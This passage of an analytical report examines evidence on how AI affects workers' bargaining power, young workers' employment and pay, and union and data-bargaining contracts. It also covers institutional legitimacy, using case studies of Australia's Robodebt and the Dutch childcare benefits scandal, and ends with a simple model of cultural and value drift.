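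share = θ / (μ(1 + m)).

The gap m, called the markdown, is the part of the formula that best reflects leverage. If θ is 0.7, the price markup μ is 1.1 and m is 0.1, workers get 58 per cent of the firm's income. New software that lowers θ to 0.6 reduces their share to 50 per cent without changing the markdown. A rise in the markdown from 0.1 to 0.28 would reduce the share to the same level, so someone who sees only the falling share cannot tell which change caused it. *Do Temporary Workers Face Higher Wage Markdowns?* (2025) separates some of the causes in the Indian car industry. For permanent factory workers, labour's share was about 2 per cent lower when the price markup was 10 per cent higher, and 20 per cent lower when the ratio of what a worker brings in to the wage was 10 per cent higher.

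Economists often estimate the markdown from how readily workers leave. Suppose a firm picks the wage w that maximises (p − w) × L(w), where p is what each worker brings in and L(w) is the number of people who will work there at that wage. The best wage for the firm satisfies

(p − w) / w = 1/ε,

where ε is the percentage by which its workforce grows when it raises pay by 1 per cent. If workers have good alternatives, ε is large and the markdown is small, because even a slight pay cut would cost the firm many people. This method assumes that the employer sets pay alone, so it suits an office without a union better than a film studio that negotiates with one.

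Rent sharing is the part of a firm's extra earnings that reaches its workers. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) compared American firms that won valuable patents with similar firms whose applications failed, and found that workers got about 30 cents of each extra dollar. But rent sharing can stay the same while workers lose leverage. In the bargaining example, the worker's income falls after the firm buys its AI system, but the worker still gets half of any extra output.

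A high quit rate usually means that workers can find better jobs. A low rate is harder to interpret, because workers may be content or may have nowhere better to go. The US rate fell from about 3 per cent of employees a month in early 2022 to about 2 per cent in 2025, but it fell in many kinds of work, so the overall rate is little evidence of AI's effect.

Strikes are even harder to interpret. The economist John Hicks observed in 1932 that a strike hurts both sides, so if they agreed about who would win, they could settle without one. A strong union may therefore get what it wants without ever striking, and a wave of strikes may mean only that unions and employers have misjudged each other. Contract terms at least show what workers obtained, but union contracts cover only about a tenth of American employees, and a clause protects workers only if they can find out when the employer breaks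 it.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known labour-market evidence on AI is about employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the records continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into five groups.

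Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

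Most of the gap comes from slower hiring. Young people already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Employment of young people fell in occupations where people mostly have Claude, Anthropic's AI model, do tasks for them, but it did not fall in the same way where people mostly use Claude to help them do the tasks themselves. This pattern is some of the better evidence that AI is involved, since high interest rates or a general hiring slump would not obviously produce it.

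Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the fall in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed shrinks from 18 to 9 per cent. That adjustment may remove a false signal, or it may remove part of the real one, because AI is good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach. The payroll sample also differs from the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 per cent in the payroll data but 2 per cent in a large government survey, where the margin of error includes zero.

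*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise beginners who work from home, and beginners learn more slowly there, so firms prefer people who already know the job. The occupations that can be done from home are largely those that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

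The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. For remote work, its standard comparison is roughly the gap between construction carpenters and financial analysts. When remote work and AI were tested separately, a difference of that size in either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. With both in the same equation, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also hired fewer juniors later.

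In the payroll data, though, allowing for remote work reduces the estimated fall only from 18 to 15 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that the disagreement comes from differences in the data. They use payroll records and identify juniors by age, whereas Lambert and Schindler use online profiles and advertisements and identify juniors mainly by the job's rank. The effects of remote work and AI may also overlap. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. He suggests that remote work had already split junior jobs into separate routine tasks that AI could then take over. If so, no single equation can cleanly divide the decline between the two causes.

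Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant relative increase in unemployment among recent American college graduates. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites this result among the evidence against a strong effect of AI. It also cites a German study in which the link between AI and young people's employment was not statistically significant after allowing for remote work and the recession.

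These results are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to write software and now works in a shop is not unemployed. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the payroll sample fell by only 2 per cent, because employment in less exposed jobs grew. The graduate has still lost leverage, because the threat to leave for a software job is no longer credible. Low hiring in general could have the same effect. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, considers low hiring a major cause of young graduates' difficulties in its report *Class of 2026*.

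Rost and Stephany come closer to measuring the employer's outside option. In mid-2026 they asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. One randomly chosen group considered standardised entry-level tasks, and the other considered ones that required judgement and knowledge of the context. On a five-point scale, managers were 0.54 points less willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior for the tasks requiring judgement than for the standardised ones. So a junior's leverage seems to depend more on the type of work than on being a junior. The managers also expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years. They expected the largest drop for juniors, but also a drop for experienced staff, where Rost and Stephany had predicted a rise. The survey measured intentions, and managers may act differently when they have a real vacancy to fill.

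### Pay and the ability to leave

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) studied pay and job changes in American industries such as finance, information and professional services. They compared jobs at the 90th percentile of AI exposure with jobs at the 10th, before and after the release of ChatGPT, allowing for remote work. In official statistics for 2025, median pay in the more exposed jobs was 4.9 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with pay in the less exposed jobs, while employment showed no detectable change. In data that the company Revelio assembles from online profiles, job advertisements and other sources, advertised pay in the more exposed jobs had fallen by 8.7 per cent and starting pay by 10.8 per cent, relative to the less exposed jobs, by mid-2026.

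Junior positions had the largest losses, about 7.5 per cent of starting pay, and these affected juniors over 40 as well as younger ones. The estimate for senior positions was not statistically significant. The size of the effect in the official data depends heavily on how one weights the occupations. The effect shrinks by almost three quarters without Azar and colleagues' adjustment for differences between exposed and unexposed jobs, but it remains statistically significant.

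The results on job changes bear more directly on leverage. The share of workers who moved straight to another job each year fell by 2.8 percentage points more in exposed jobs, equal to over a quarter of its earlier level. Moves into lasting non-employment did not change significantly. People in exposed jobs were therefore keeping them but moving to new ones less often, perhaps because they had fewer options.

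Azar and colleagues then estimated η, the percentage by which a 1 per cent pay rise reduces a worker's chance of leaving. Higher pay also attracts recruits. If both effects are equally strong, ε is 2η and the markdown is 1/(2η). The table gives the resulting markdowns as a percentage of the wage.

| Workers' exposure to AI | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Least exposed fifth | 26.7 | 36.9 |
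| Most exposed fifth | 9.7 | 17.0 |

In the most exposed jobs, a worker who earned $30 an hour brought in about $32.90 before and $35.10 after. Azar and colleagues emphasise that the markdown grew by 75 per cent in these jobs, compared with 38 per cent in the least exposed jobs. In percentage points, however, it grew more in the least exposed jobs (10 points, compared with 7). Workers whom AI hardly affects seem to have lost leverage too, so part of the change probably has another cause, such as the end of the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. Azar and colleagues treat the markdowns as an illustration, and the calculation would be wrong wherever pay depends on bargaining.

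Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found little difference in pay, and starting pay among young new hires in the payroll data had no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Both sources have weaknesses. Revelio estimates most starting wages from details such as job title, place and rank, although the advertised wages it observes directly also fell. The ADP records contain actual base pay but omit bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and the sample leans towards large firms that survived the whole period. For now, the evidence that exposed workers change jobs less is stronger than the evidence that they earn less.

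### Where leverage comes from

Labour economists study events that change workers' outside options, which a bargaining game takes as given. In *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (2020), Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues examined four reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria. Standard versions of Nash's model predict that an extra dollar of benefit should raise wages by 24 to 48 cents, because it makes unemployment less painful, but wages rose by less than one cent. Workers apparently do not bargain by threatening to become unemployed, so the fall in moves between employers is more worrying than a cut in benefits would be.

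Workers' leverage can also affect which jobs firms automate. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2024) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms have most to gain from automating jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose software can do either of two jobs for 35 an hour, and the workers in both could earn 30 elsewhere. If one job pays 30 and the other pays 40 because of a union contract, the firm will automate only the second. A game that starts after the firm has bought the software leaves out the workers' earlier success in bargaining, which helped cause the purchase.

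Industrial relations researchers look more closely at how workers are organised. In *Forces of Labor* (2003), the sociologist Beverly Silver distinguished the power workers have because their skills are scarce from the power they have because stopping their work disrupts the rest of production. Dockworkers have the second kind even when many people could learn the job. Workers gain a third kind by forming unions and parties. AI could reduce any one of these without affecting the others.

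Workers also have to agree on what they want before they can bargain for it together. *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (Walton and McKersie, 1965) describes how union negotiators bargain with their own members as well as with the employer. Older members may want higher pensions while younger ones want limits on AI. A game-theoretic model that treats the union as one player with fixed aims omits this internal bargaining, even though an employer who can split the members may not need to concede anything.

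### Two contracts on AI

The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, was on strike from 2 May to 27 September 2023. It wanted the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that nobody would train AI on its members' work. The studios initially offered annual meetings to discuss technology.

The contract that ended the strike gave the writers much of what they wanted on the use of AI. A studio may give a writer an AI-generated draft, but it must disclose the draft's origin and cannot treat it as source material to reduce the writer's pay or credit. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio cannot require it. On the training of AI with writers' work, the guild only kept its right to argue that the practice is illegal.

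The writers had both kinds of structural power that Silver describes. Studios could not easily replace them, and without scripts, work stopped for directors, crews and actors. Many drivers and crew members refused to cross picket lines, and the actors began their own strike in July. Copyright law also helped the writers. In August 2023 a federal court confirmed that a work made by a machine alone has no copyright in the United States, so a studio that used no human writers might not have owned its scripts.

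Video-game performers in the union SAG-AFTRA struck against major game companies from July 2024 until the union suspended the strike in June 2025. The resulting agreement requires companies to get a performer's consent before creating a digital replica of their voice or performance. It also lets performers suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that clause, a company could keep generating a striking performer's lines, and the next strike would cost it much less. The clause therefore protects performers' leverage in future disputes as well as their current pay.

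Both unions were in an unusually strong position to bargain, because they already had industry-wide contracts and members whom audiences or producers valued individually. In the United States, most people in jobs exposed to AI, such as programmers and customer service staff, have no union. The two unions' contracts show that organised workers can set terms for AI while employers still need them, but they are poor evidence of what most workers could obtain.

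### Bargaining over data

AI companies may still need people's information after they need less human labour. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users bargain over this information together. These groups would pool the rights to their information in organisations they trust, which would negotiate with AI companies over what the companies may do with it, what they must report and how much they pay.

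In a competitive market, prices tend towards the cost of producing one more unit, which is close to zero for a copy of an article. Vincent and colleagues argue that copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting insights from large amounts of text have kept the price higher. They expect AI to remove much of that effort, so that the value goes to whoever has the computers and capital to exploit information on a large scale. People would then have less reason to produce new information, which would eventually harm AI models too.

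A coalition addresses the problem of the two hundred clerks whose corrections train their replacement. One newspaper that withholds its archive barely affects an AI model, but a thousand doing so together might affect it noticeably. Vincent and colleagues ask governments to clarify that such coalitions do not break competition law, which normally forbids sellers from fixing prices together. They also ask researchers to develop better ways to estimate how much a given piece of data improves a model, because both sides need to know what the data is worth to bargain sensibly.

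Copying remains the greatest difficulty. Companies have already trained on much of the public web, so a coalition can withhold only what its members produce from now on. Vincent and colleagues note that AI companies also try to train on the output of rival models, so a company could refuse to pay a coalition and train on the output of a competitor's model that had paid for the data. They urge producers to block this indirect training as far as they can.

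Courts may weaken the coalition's position further. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought and scanned, though he did not excuse its library of pirated copies. If other courts agree, an AI company that reaches no deal with authors can buy one copy of each book instead, so authors will struggle to get much more than that price.

Vincent and colleagues consider regulation and open models inadequate alternatives, because AI companies have too much political influence and open models still favour those who can afford to run them. But their own plan depends on governments changing competition law, so it would face the same political opposition. It would also help people unequally. A medical researcher with rare data might do well, while a cleaner whose work produces little data useful for a model would gain almost nothing.

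### Effects on political influence

These studies measure employment, pay, job changes or managers' plans. None measures whether workers who lose leverage at work also lose influence over government. Most rank jobs by what AI could do in them, without observing whether the employer uses it.

Some evidence from before generative AI links union strength to election results. *From the Bargaining Table to the Ballot Box* (Feigenbaum, Hertel-Fernandez and Williamson, 2018) examines "right-to-work" laws, which weaken American unions by stopping them from requiring payments from everyone they represent. Comparing neighbouring counties across state borders, it estimates that these laws cut the Democratic share of the presidential vote by 3.5 percentage points and also lowered turnout. In that case, though, legislators weakened the unions on purpose, and the unions had money and members to lose.

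AI may work differently, because many of the people it affects first are graduates who never belonged to a union. They influence politics in other ways, such as voting at high rates, donating money and giving governments expert advice. A young programmer who cannot find a first job can still vote, and may do so more angrily. To learn whether such people lose influence, researchers would have to follow the same places for years, recording which employers adopt AI, who votes and donates, and whose demands become law. The payroll data used to identify the gap in young people's employment cover less than four years since ChatGPT's release and include nothing about politics.

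## Surveys and public failures as evidence on institutional legitimacy

People who lose influence over a government may still obey it willingly if they believe it has the right to decide. AI could slowly erode that belief. It may make public decisions faster and more accurate while leaving the people affected without reasons they can dispute or officials they can hold to account.

### Trust and the right to decide

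Game theorists usually study trust, which is narrower than legitimacy. *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995) describes a well-known experiment in which Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe gave people $10 each and let them send any part of it to a stranger in another room. The experimenters tripled whatever was sent, and the stranger decided how much to return. Of 32 senders, 30 sent something. Senders gave $5.16 on average and got back $4.66. Someone who cares only about money should send a dollar if she expects more than a dollar in return, so trust in this game is an expectation about what another player will do.

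Legitimacy and trust can each exist without the other. A voter may expect a new government to waste her taxes and still think it has the right to collect them because it won the election. A shopkeeper may be quite sure that a gangster who takes protection money will keep his side of the bargain, without thinking he has any right to the money. A modeller can add a payoff for obeying a rightful authority, but then needs evidence about where that payoff comes from.

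The sociologist Max Weber argued in *Economy and Society* (1922) that self-interest and habit are unreliable foundations for rule, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. In a modern state, people mostly see legitimacy in properly enacted laws and in the officials who act within them. In 1965 the political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is satisfaction with what a government delivers, from diffuse support, a store of goodwill that helps people tolerate decisions they dislike. A faster benefits office could raise specific support within months, but diffuse support changes more slowly, so a government could drain it for years before anyone noticed.

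David Beetham objected in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) that Weber had reduced legitimacy to whatever people believe. Beetham also asked whether those in power follow the rules, whether shared values justify the rules, and whether the governed show their consent, for example by voting. An agency can break the rules for years while the public still believes it is legitimate.

### Why people in Chicago obeyed the law

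The psychologist Tom Tyler studied where legitimacy comes from in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). In 1984 his interviewers telephoned 1,575 Chicago residents and asked about their encounters with the police and courts. They also asked how often people broke everyday laws, for example by speeding, littering, parking illegally or shoplifting inexpensive items. A year later they interviewed 804 of them again, so Tyler could compare a person's views before and after an encounter.

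People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often, even after Tyler controlled for how likely they thought punishment was. Their own moral views mattered even more. After an encounter, people's opinion of the authorities depended mainly on whether the procedure seemed fair, and much less on whether they got what they wanted. They judged fairness partly by whether they could present their case, whether the officials seemed honest and tried to be fair, and whether anyone could correct a mistake.

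If Tyler is right, an office that replaces its staff with a more accurate program could still lose legitimacy, because accuracy is only one part of what people look for. However, he measured obedience by asking people to report their own offences, which were mostly minor. People who already respect the police may also describe the same traffic stop more favourably. In *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), a review of the later research, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded that perceived fairness, legitimacy and obedience tend to go together, but that researchers had not shown that fairer treatment causes people to obey.

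### Experiments with human and machine decisions

Survey experiments deal with part of this problem by randomly varying who makes a decision. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that people considered a human judge fairer than an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a ruling people could understand, and in some comparisons it disappeared. Participants who preferred the human judge doubted the AI's accuracy and thoroughness more than its ability to listen. If those doubts explain their preference, better AI could remove much of the objection.

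People also distinguish between AI that advises and AI that decides. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a German experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, who asked 572 people about ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Participants considered AI acting alone illegitimate. They judged the process and results of a system combining AI with elected institutions about as favourably as those of the existing system, but thought the existing system gave citizens more say.

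The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) comes closest to testing the slow loss of legitimacy. It covered taxes, welfare and policing, and 1,198 people took part in the welfare case. They read different descriptions of the government's use of AI. One stressed efficiency, while others stressed that the government might come to depend on the system, that people could not easily challenge its decisions, or that people could not understand them. The table gives the effects in points, relative to a comparison group that averaged 2.97 for trust in government and 4.24 for feeling a loss of control.

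| What the description stressed | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | +0.67 | +0.23 |
| Dependence on the system | −0.24 | +1.20 |
| Decisions hard to challenge | −0.20 | +1.14 |
| Decisions hard to understand | −0.40 | +1.34 |

Efficiency raised trust but did not restore a sense of control. It may even have weakened that sense, although the result narrowly missed statistical significance. People who read that decisions were hard to challenge felt much less in control, but their trust fell by an amount small enough to be due to chance. A government that watched only its trust ratings could therefore overlook the lost sense of control. The study calls this pattern "failure-by-success" because early gains hide later harms.

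Attitudes to legal advice show a similar split. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents agreed slightly, on average, that the benefits of AI in legal consultation outweigh the risks (3.29 on a five-point scale). Their average rating of AI as fair, unbiased and trustworthy was 2.92, just below the midpoint.

Some people prefer automated decisions to human ones. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) asked 958 Dutch people to judge specific decisions in health, justice and the media, and they often rated AI at least as highly as human experts. People have less to lose from automation if they expect officials to be prejudiced. In a study of traffic enforcement in the United States, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser (2021) found that Black respondents viewed automated cameras more favourably when the police force had few Black officers.

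People often say they prefer AI because it has no interests of its own. One experiment in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) asked 302 people about AI either making moral decisions or checking that others followed moral rules. The average preference for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. In the checking group, 35 per cent mentioned AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18 per cent in the deciding group. The study was about consumers, but it suggests that a government might gain legitimacy by using AI to check its officials.

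AI can also help people accept decisions they disagree with. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, had an AI interviewer collect personal experiences related to policy questions and displayed them alongside predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants then saw decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate and understood the other side better. The AI gave people more reasons to consider, unlike a program that refuses without explanation.

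The participants in these experiments had no benefit to lose and no order to obey, so their answers are weak evidence of how they would act. Two public failures affected people who did have something to lose.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the welfare department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period in question, and compared each fortnight's figure with the income the person had reported when claiming benefits. If the two differed, the person had to explain why. Anyone who failed to do so owed a debt, which the department could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

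Suppose a casual worker earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next 13, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight over the year. The scheme would therefore show A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits, and she would have to prove she had earned nothing. As a lawyer explains in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, the law required a person's earnings to be established for particular fortnights, and an annual average cannot do that.

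People also had little information they could use to dispute a debt. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the department's letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods gave no telephone number. Staff at local offices often could not resolve the matter either.

Robodebt's technology was simple. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017) noted that the calculation itself had not changed, only the information that went into it. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme described fixed business rules that stayed in place until a person changed them. The department had mainly removed people from the process.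 The Commission's report, quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), concludes that in one phase nobody meaningfully reviewed debts before the notices went out.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia. It kept using income averaging even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected the practice and lawyers had advised that it was unlawful. Individuals could therefore win their appeals without stopping the scheme. The tribunal did not publish these first-stage decisions, so a successful appeal did little to help other people. The government stopped the practice only in November 2019, when it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

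The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal", a phrase Albanese repeated as prime minister in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) then investigated six people. In March 2026 it published its finding that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (*Operation Myrtleford executive summary*). One had misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021.

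### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance, based on estimates, and settles the difference later. After benefit fraud by a criminal gang caused a political outcry in 2013, the authority stepped up its checks. It began scoring applications with a risk-classification model, a statistical program trained on past files, and officials examined those with high scores. One factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. A separate anti-fraud team treated all customers of certain childcare agencies as suspects, and stopped payments to more than 200 families because of their link to a single agency.

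Officials then applied an all-or-nothing rule that ruined people. If a parent received €10,000 in benefit and had to pay €1,000 of the childcare costs herself, but could prove payment of only €900, the authority demanded all €10,000 back. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which barred them from ordinary repayment plans. Parents could appeal, but the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the rule until October 2019.

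In 2017 the National Ombudsman called the treatment of one group of families disproportionately harsh. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that basic principles of the rule of law had been violated. The committee blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as ministers and the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021.

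The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) says that the authorities wrongly accused 26,000 families because of an algorithm, which it describes as AI. The government later recognised many more parents as victims, roughly 40,000 by 2025. The OECD's account also puts too much weight on the algorithm. The model unfairly influenced whom officials checked, but if they had picked families by lottery, a parent who was €100 short would still have had to repay €10,000. The model was a much simpler kind of AI than today's language models, and the harshest decisions came from people applying a rule that judges had approved.

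### What trust surveys can detect

If such failures damage legitimacy, one might expect trust in national government to fall. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) gives the latest figures, from a survey of 33 member countries carried out mostly in autumn 2025. On average, 40 per cent of people had high or moderately high trust, and 43 per cent had low or no trust. In the 18 countries with data for all three survey rounds, the share with high or moderately high trust was 43.2 per cent in 2021, 40.8 per cent in 2023 and 42.7 per cent in 2025.

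Trust fell in the Netherlands and rose in Australia between surveys. Neither change measures the effect of that country's scandal, because the first survey took place after Robodebt had ended and the Dutch government had resigned. Inflation, the pandemic and changes of government also affected trust in the same years. In Greece, the share of people who tended to trust the government fell from over 50 per cent in 2004 to 7 per cent in 2012, during an earlier economic collapse.

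A national survey might miss the scandal's direct effect on trust, even with a baseline from before it. Australia has about 20 million adults, and the 433,000 people in the Robodebt figures are roughly 2 per cent of that number. If all of them had stopped trusting the government, the share of adults who trust it would have fallen by about 2 percentage points, and the OECD describes changes smaller than that as relatively stable. A larger fall would have to include people who had only heard about the scheme.

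The survey also measures something closer to trust in the game theorist's sense than to legitimacy. The OECD defines trust as a belief that a person or institution will act consistently with one's expectation of positive behaviour. Someone can rate her trust in a government at 3 out of 10 and still pay her taxes because she thinks an elected government has the right to demand them. The ranking of institutions is also hard to interpret. The courts, which hear people and give reasons, are among the most trusted institutions, but so are the armed forces, which usually do neither.

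The 2025 survey asked for the first time what people expected from their government's use of AI. On average, 43 per cent were confident that it would provide services better suited to individual needs and 42 per cent that it would cut costs. Only 35 per cent were confident that it would treat people fairly and 34 per cent that the government would be open about how it used AI. While 37 per cent were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas, 36 per cent were not. People thus expect roughly what the slow loss of legitimacy would involve, which is better service but less assurance about how officials reach decisions.

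These answers are about the future and do not show whether a program has ever decided anything about the respondent, who may not know. Confidence in government AI is not reliably higher in countries where more people trust the government. We therefore cannot attribute a rise or fall in trust since 2021 to AI. To do so, researchers would need to know which offices adopted AI and when, and to compare trust among their users with trust among users of similar offices that did not adopt it.

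### Fewer mistakes and fewer ways to contest them

Appeals affect accuracy as well as acceptance. Suppose officials decide 100,000 claims a year and get 10,000 wrong, and appeals correct half of those, leaving 5,000 errors. A program then replaces the officials and gets only 6,000 wrong. But it gives no usable reasons, so appeals correct only 600 and 5,400 errors remain, more than when officials decided the claims.

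If the program improves until it gets only 4,000 wrong, and appeals still correct a tenth, 3,600 errors remain. The public is then better off on average than it was with human officials. But the 3,600 people affected have less reason to accept the result, because nobody can tell them what went wrong or take responsibility for it. Some people the program judged correctly may feel the same way, since they cannot tell whether it made a mistake.

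The change could also be hard to reverse. If few people appeal, the office needs fewer reviewers. The experienced ones retire, and their successors may never have decided a claim without the program. The law may not make up for the loss of experienced reviewers. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that rules about giving reasons and judicial review still assume a human official.

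The evidence supports parts of this account. The welfare experiment shows that efficiency can raise trust without increasing people's sense of control, and Tyler's interviews suggest that people value the chance to correct a mistake. But the robot court experiments suggest that using AI need not deprive people of reasons, since a program loses much less in perceived fairness when it holds a hearing and explains its decision. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) that explaining a decision about a visa or suspected welfare fraud did more for trust than making the algorithm accessible, though the effects varied between the two cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both measures, along with a clear route to a review and a body to audit automated decisions.

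Robodebt and the Dutch scandal are weaker evidence for the slow mechanism than they first appear. Their victims had good reason to object no matter who made the decisions, because the decisions were unlawful or grossly disproportionate. Human review did not protect them well either. The Australian government disregarded its tribunal, and Dutch judges upheld the harsh rule for years. Holding people to account eventually worked in both countries. Investigators could ask who had seen the legal advice and who had misled the Ombudsman. If a program had developed the policy from data, there might have been no meeting or memo for them to find.

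A newer Australian case involves a tool that sets the level of home care for older people. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, describes a warning about the tool from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation. The tool often underestimates what people need, and assessors are not allowed to correct its results. An older person can therefore face an assessor who agrees that the decision is wrong but cannot change it. A bill introduced in September 2026 would require agencies to tell people when an automated system has made a decision, explain the grounds for it and guarantee a right to review.

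## Experiments and text analysis on cultural and value drift

People usually complain when an institution loses legitimacy, but cultural and value drift may produce no complaints because the people who might object are changing too. Researchers therefore look for drift in what people write, say and believe after using AI.

The results depend on whether researchers measure style, opinions or values. Style is how people express themselves, for example whether they say "explore" or "delve". An opinion is a view on one question, such as whether social media is good for society. A value is a standard that someone applies to many questions, for example how much honesty matters compared with kindness. AI clearly affects style, and it can shift opinions, though most of the shift fades within months. Hardly anyone has tested whether it changes values.

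### Culture as a population

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied culture much as biologists study a population. They track the share of people who use each cultural variant, such as a particular way of greeting a guest. People get most of their variants by copying others, and they may prefer a variant because it works better, because admired people use it, or because most people already do. Boyd and Richerson call such preferences biased transmission. Selection also changes these shares, because some variants help the people who hold them survive or attract more pupils.

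This kind of model does not need players who choose strategies. People can pick up a phrase without noticing, and the modeller only needs to know how often that happens. In Bisin and Verdier's model, by contrast, parents decide how hard to work at passing on their values. *Technohybridism* (2026) recounts that the linguist Rudi Keller called language change an invisible-hand process. People speak to be understood, and together they change the language without meaning to.

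Some researchers reject the comparison with biology. *Distilling the Essence of an Evolutionary Process* (2013) argues that minds do not produce new ideas at random, so Darwinian selection may explain only a small part of how culture evolves. This objection matters less for drift, because researchers can count how many people hold a view without a theory of where new views come from.

In 2023 Levin Brinkmann and colleagues introduced the term "machine culture" for culture that machines help to generate, transmit and select. For example, a chatbot can write a new bedtime story or summarise an old one, and a recommendation program can decide which stories people see. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) points out that such programs also change whom people learn from.

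*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, 2025) examines when people keep using a strategy that a machine discovered. They must be able to learn it, teach it to others, and see that it works better. Moral attitudes seldom have such a visible payoff, so drift in them would have to spread some other way, such as through repetition.

### A simple recursion

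Suppose a share p of a population thinks it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings. In each period, people take a share m of what they learn about such matters from AI and the rest from one another. The AI supports the view in a share a of its answers. The share of people who hold the view in the next period is then

p(next) = (1 − m)p + ma.

Let p start at 0.5, with a = 0.8 and m = 0.1. After one period p is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53. Each period closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the people and the AI, so after t periods

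p = 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.9^t.

After ten periods p is about 0.70, and in the long run it reaches 0.8. If people got only a twentieth of their learning from AI, p would be 0.62 after ten periods but would still end at 0.8. The amount people learn from AI therefore affects how fast p drifts but not its final value, which depends on the AI's answers.

The same equation applies to differences between countries. If 20 per cent of people in one country and 60 per cent in another hold the view, and both countries use the same AI to the same extent, the 40-point gap shrinks to 14 points after ten periods, whatever the AI's own position is.

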